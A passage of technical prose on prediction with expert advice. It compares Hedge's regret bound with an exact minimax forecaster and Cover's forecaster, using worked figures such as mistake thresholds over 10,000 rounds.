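The better constants matter most when the best expert is only slightly better than chance. Over 10,000 rounds with five experts, Hedge's bound guarantees beating coin tossing if the best expert makes at most about 4,910 mistakes. The exact solution raises this limit to about 4,930. If the best expert makes 4,000 mistakes, the exact solution raises the guaranteed share of right guesses only from 59.1 to 59.3 per cent.

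The saving also applies only to the largest regret. Against a balanced adversary such as comb, Hedge, the exact forecaster and a forecaster that follows an expert at random all have the same expected regret. With the two constant experts, any forecaster that does worse than Cover's on some sequences must do better on others, because every forecaster has the same regret averaged over all sequences. On 100 ones in a row, for example, Cover's forecaster has a regret of 4.0 mistakes, and Hedge with its tuned learning rate has about 3.2.

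The constants in the table also assume that the adversary can make any group of experts right. Real experts may be easier to compete with. For example, the minimax regret against the two constant experts stays at 0.40√T after adding a hundred experts who each repeat one fixed probability.
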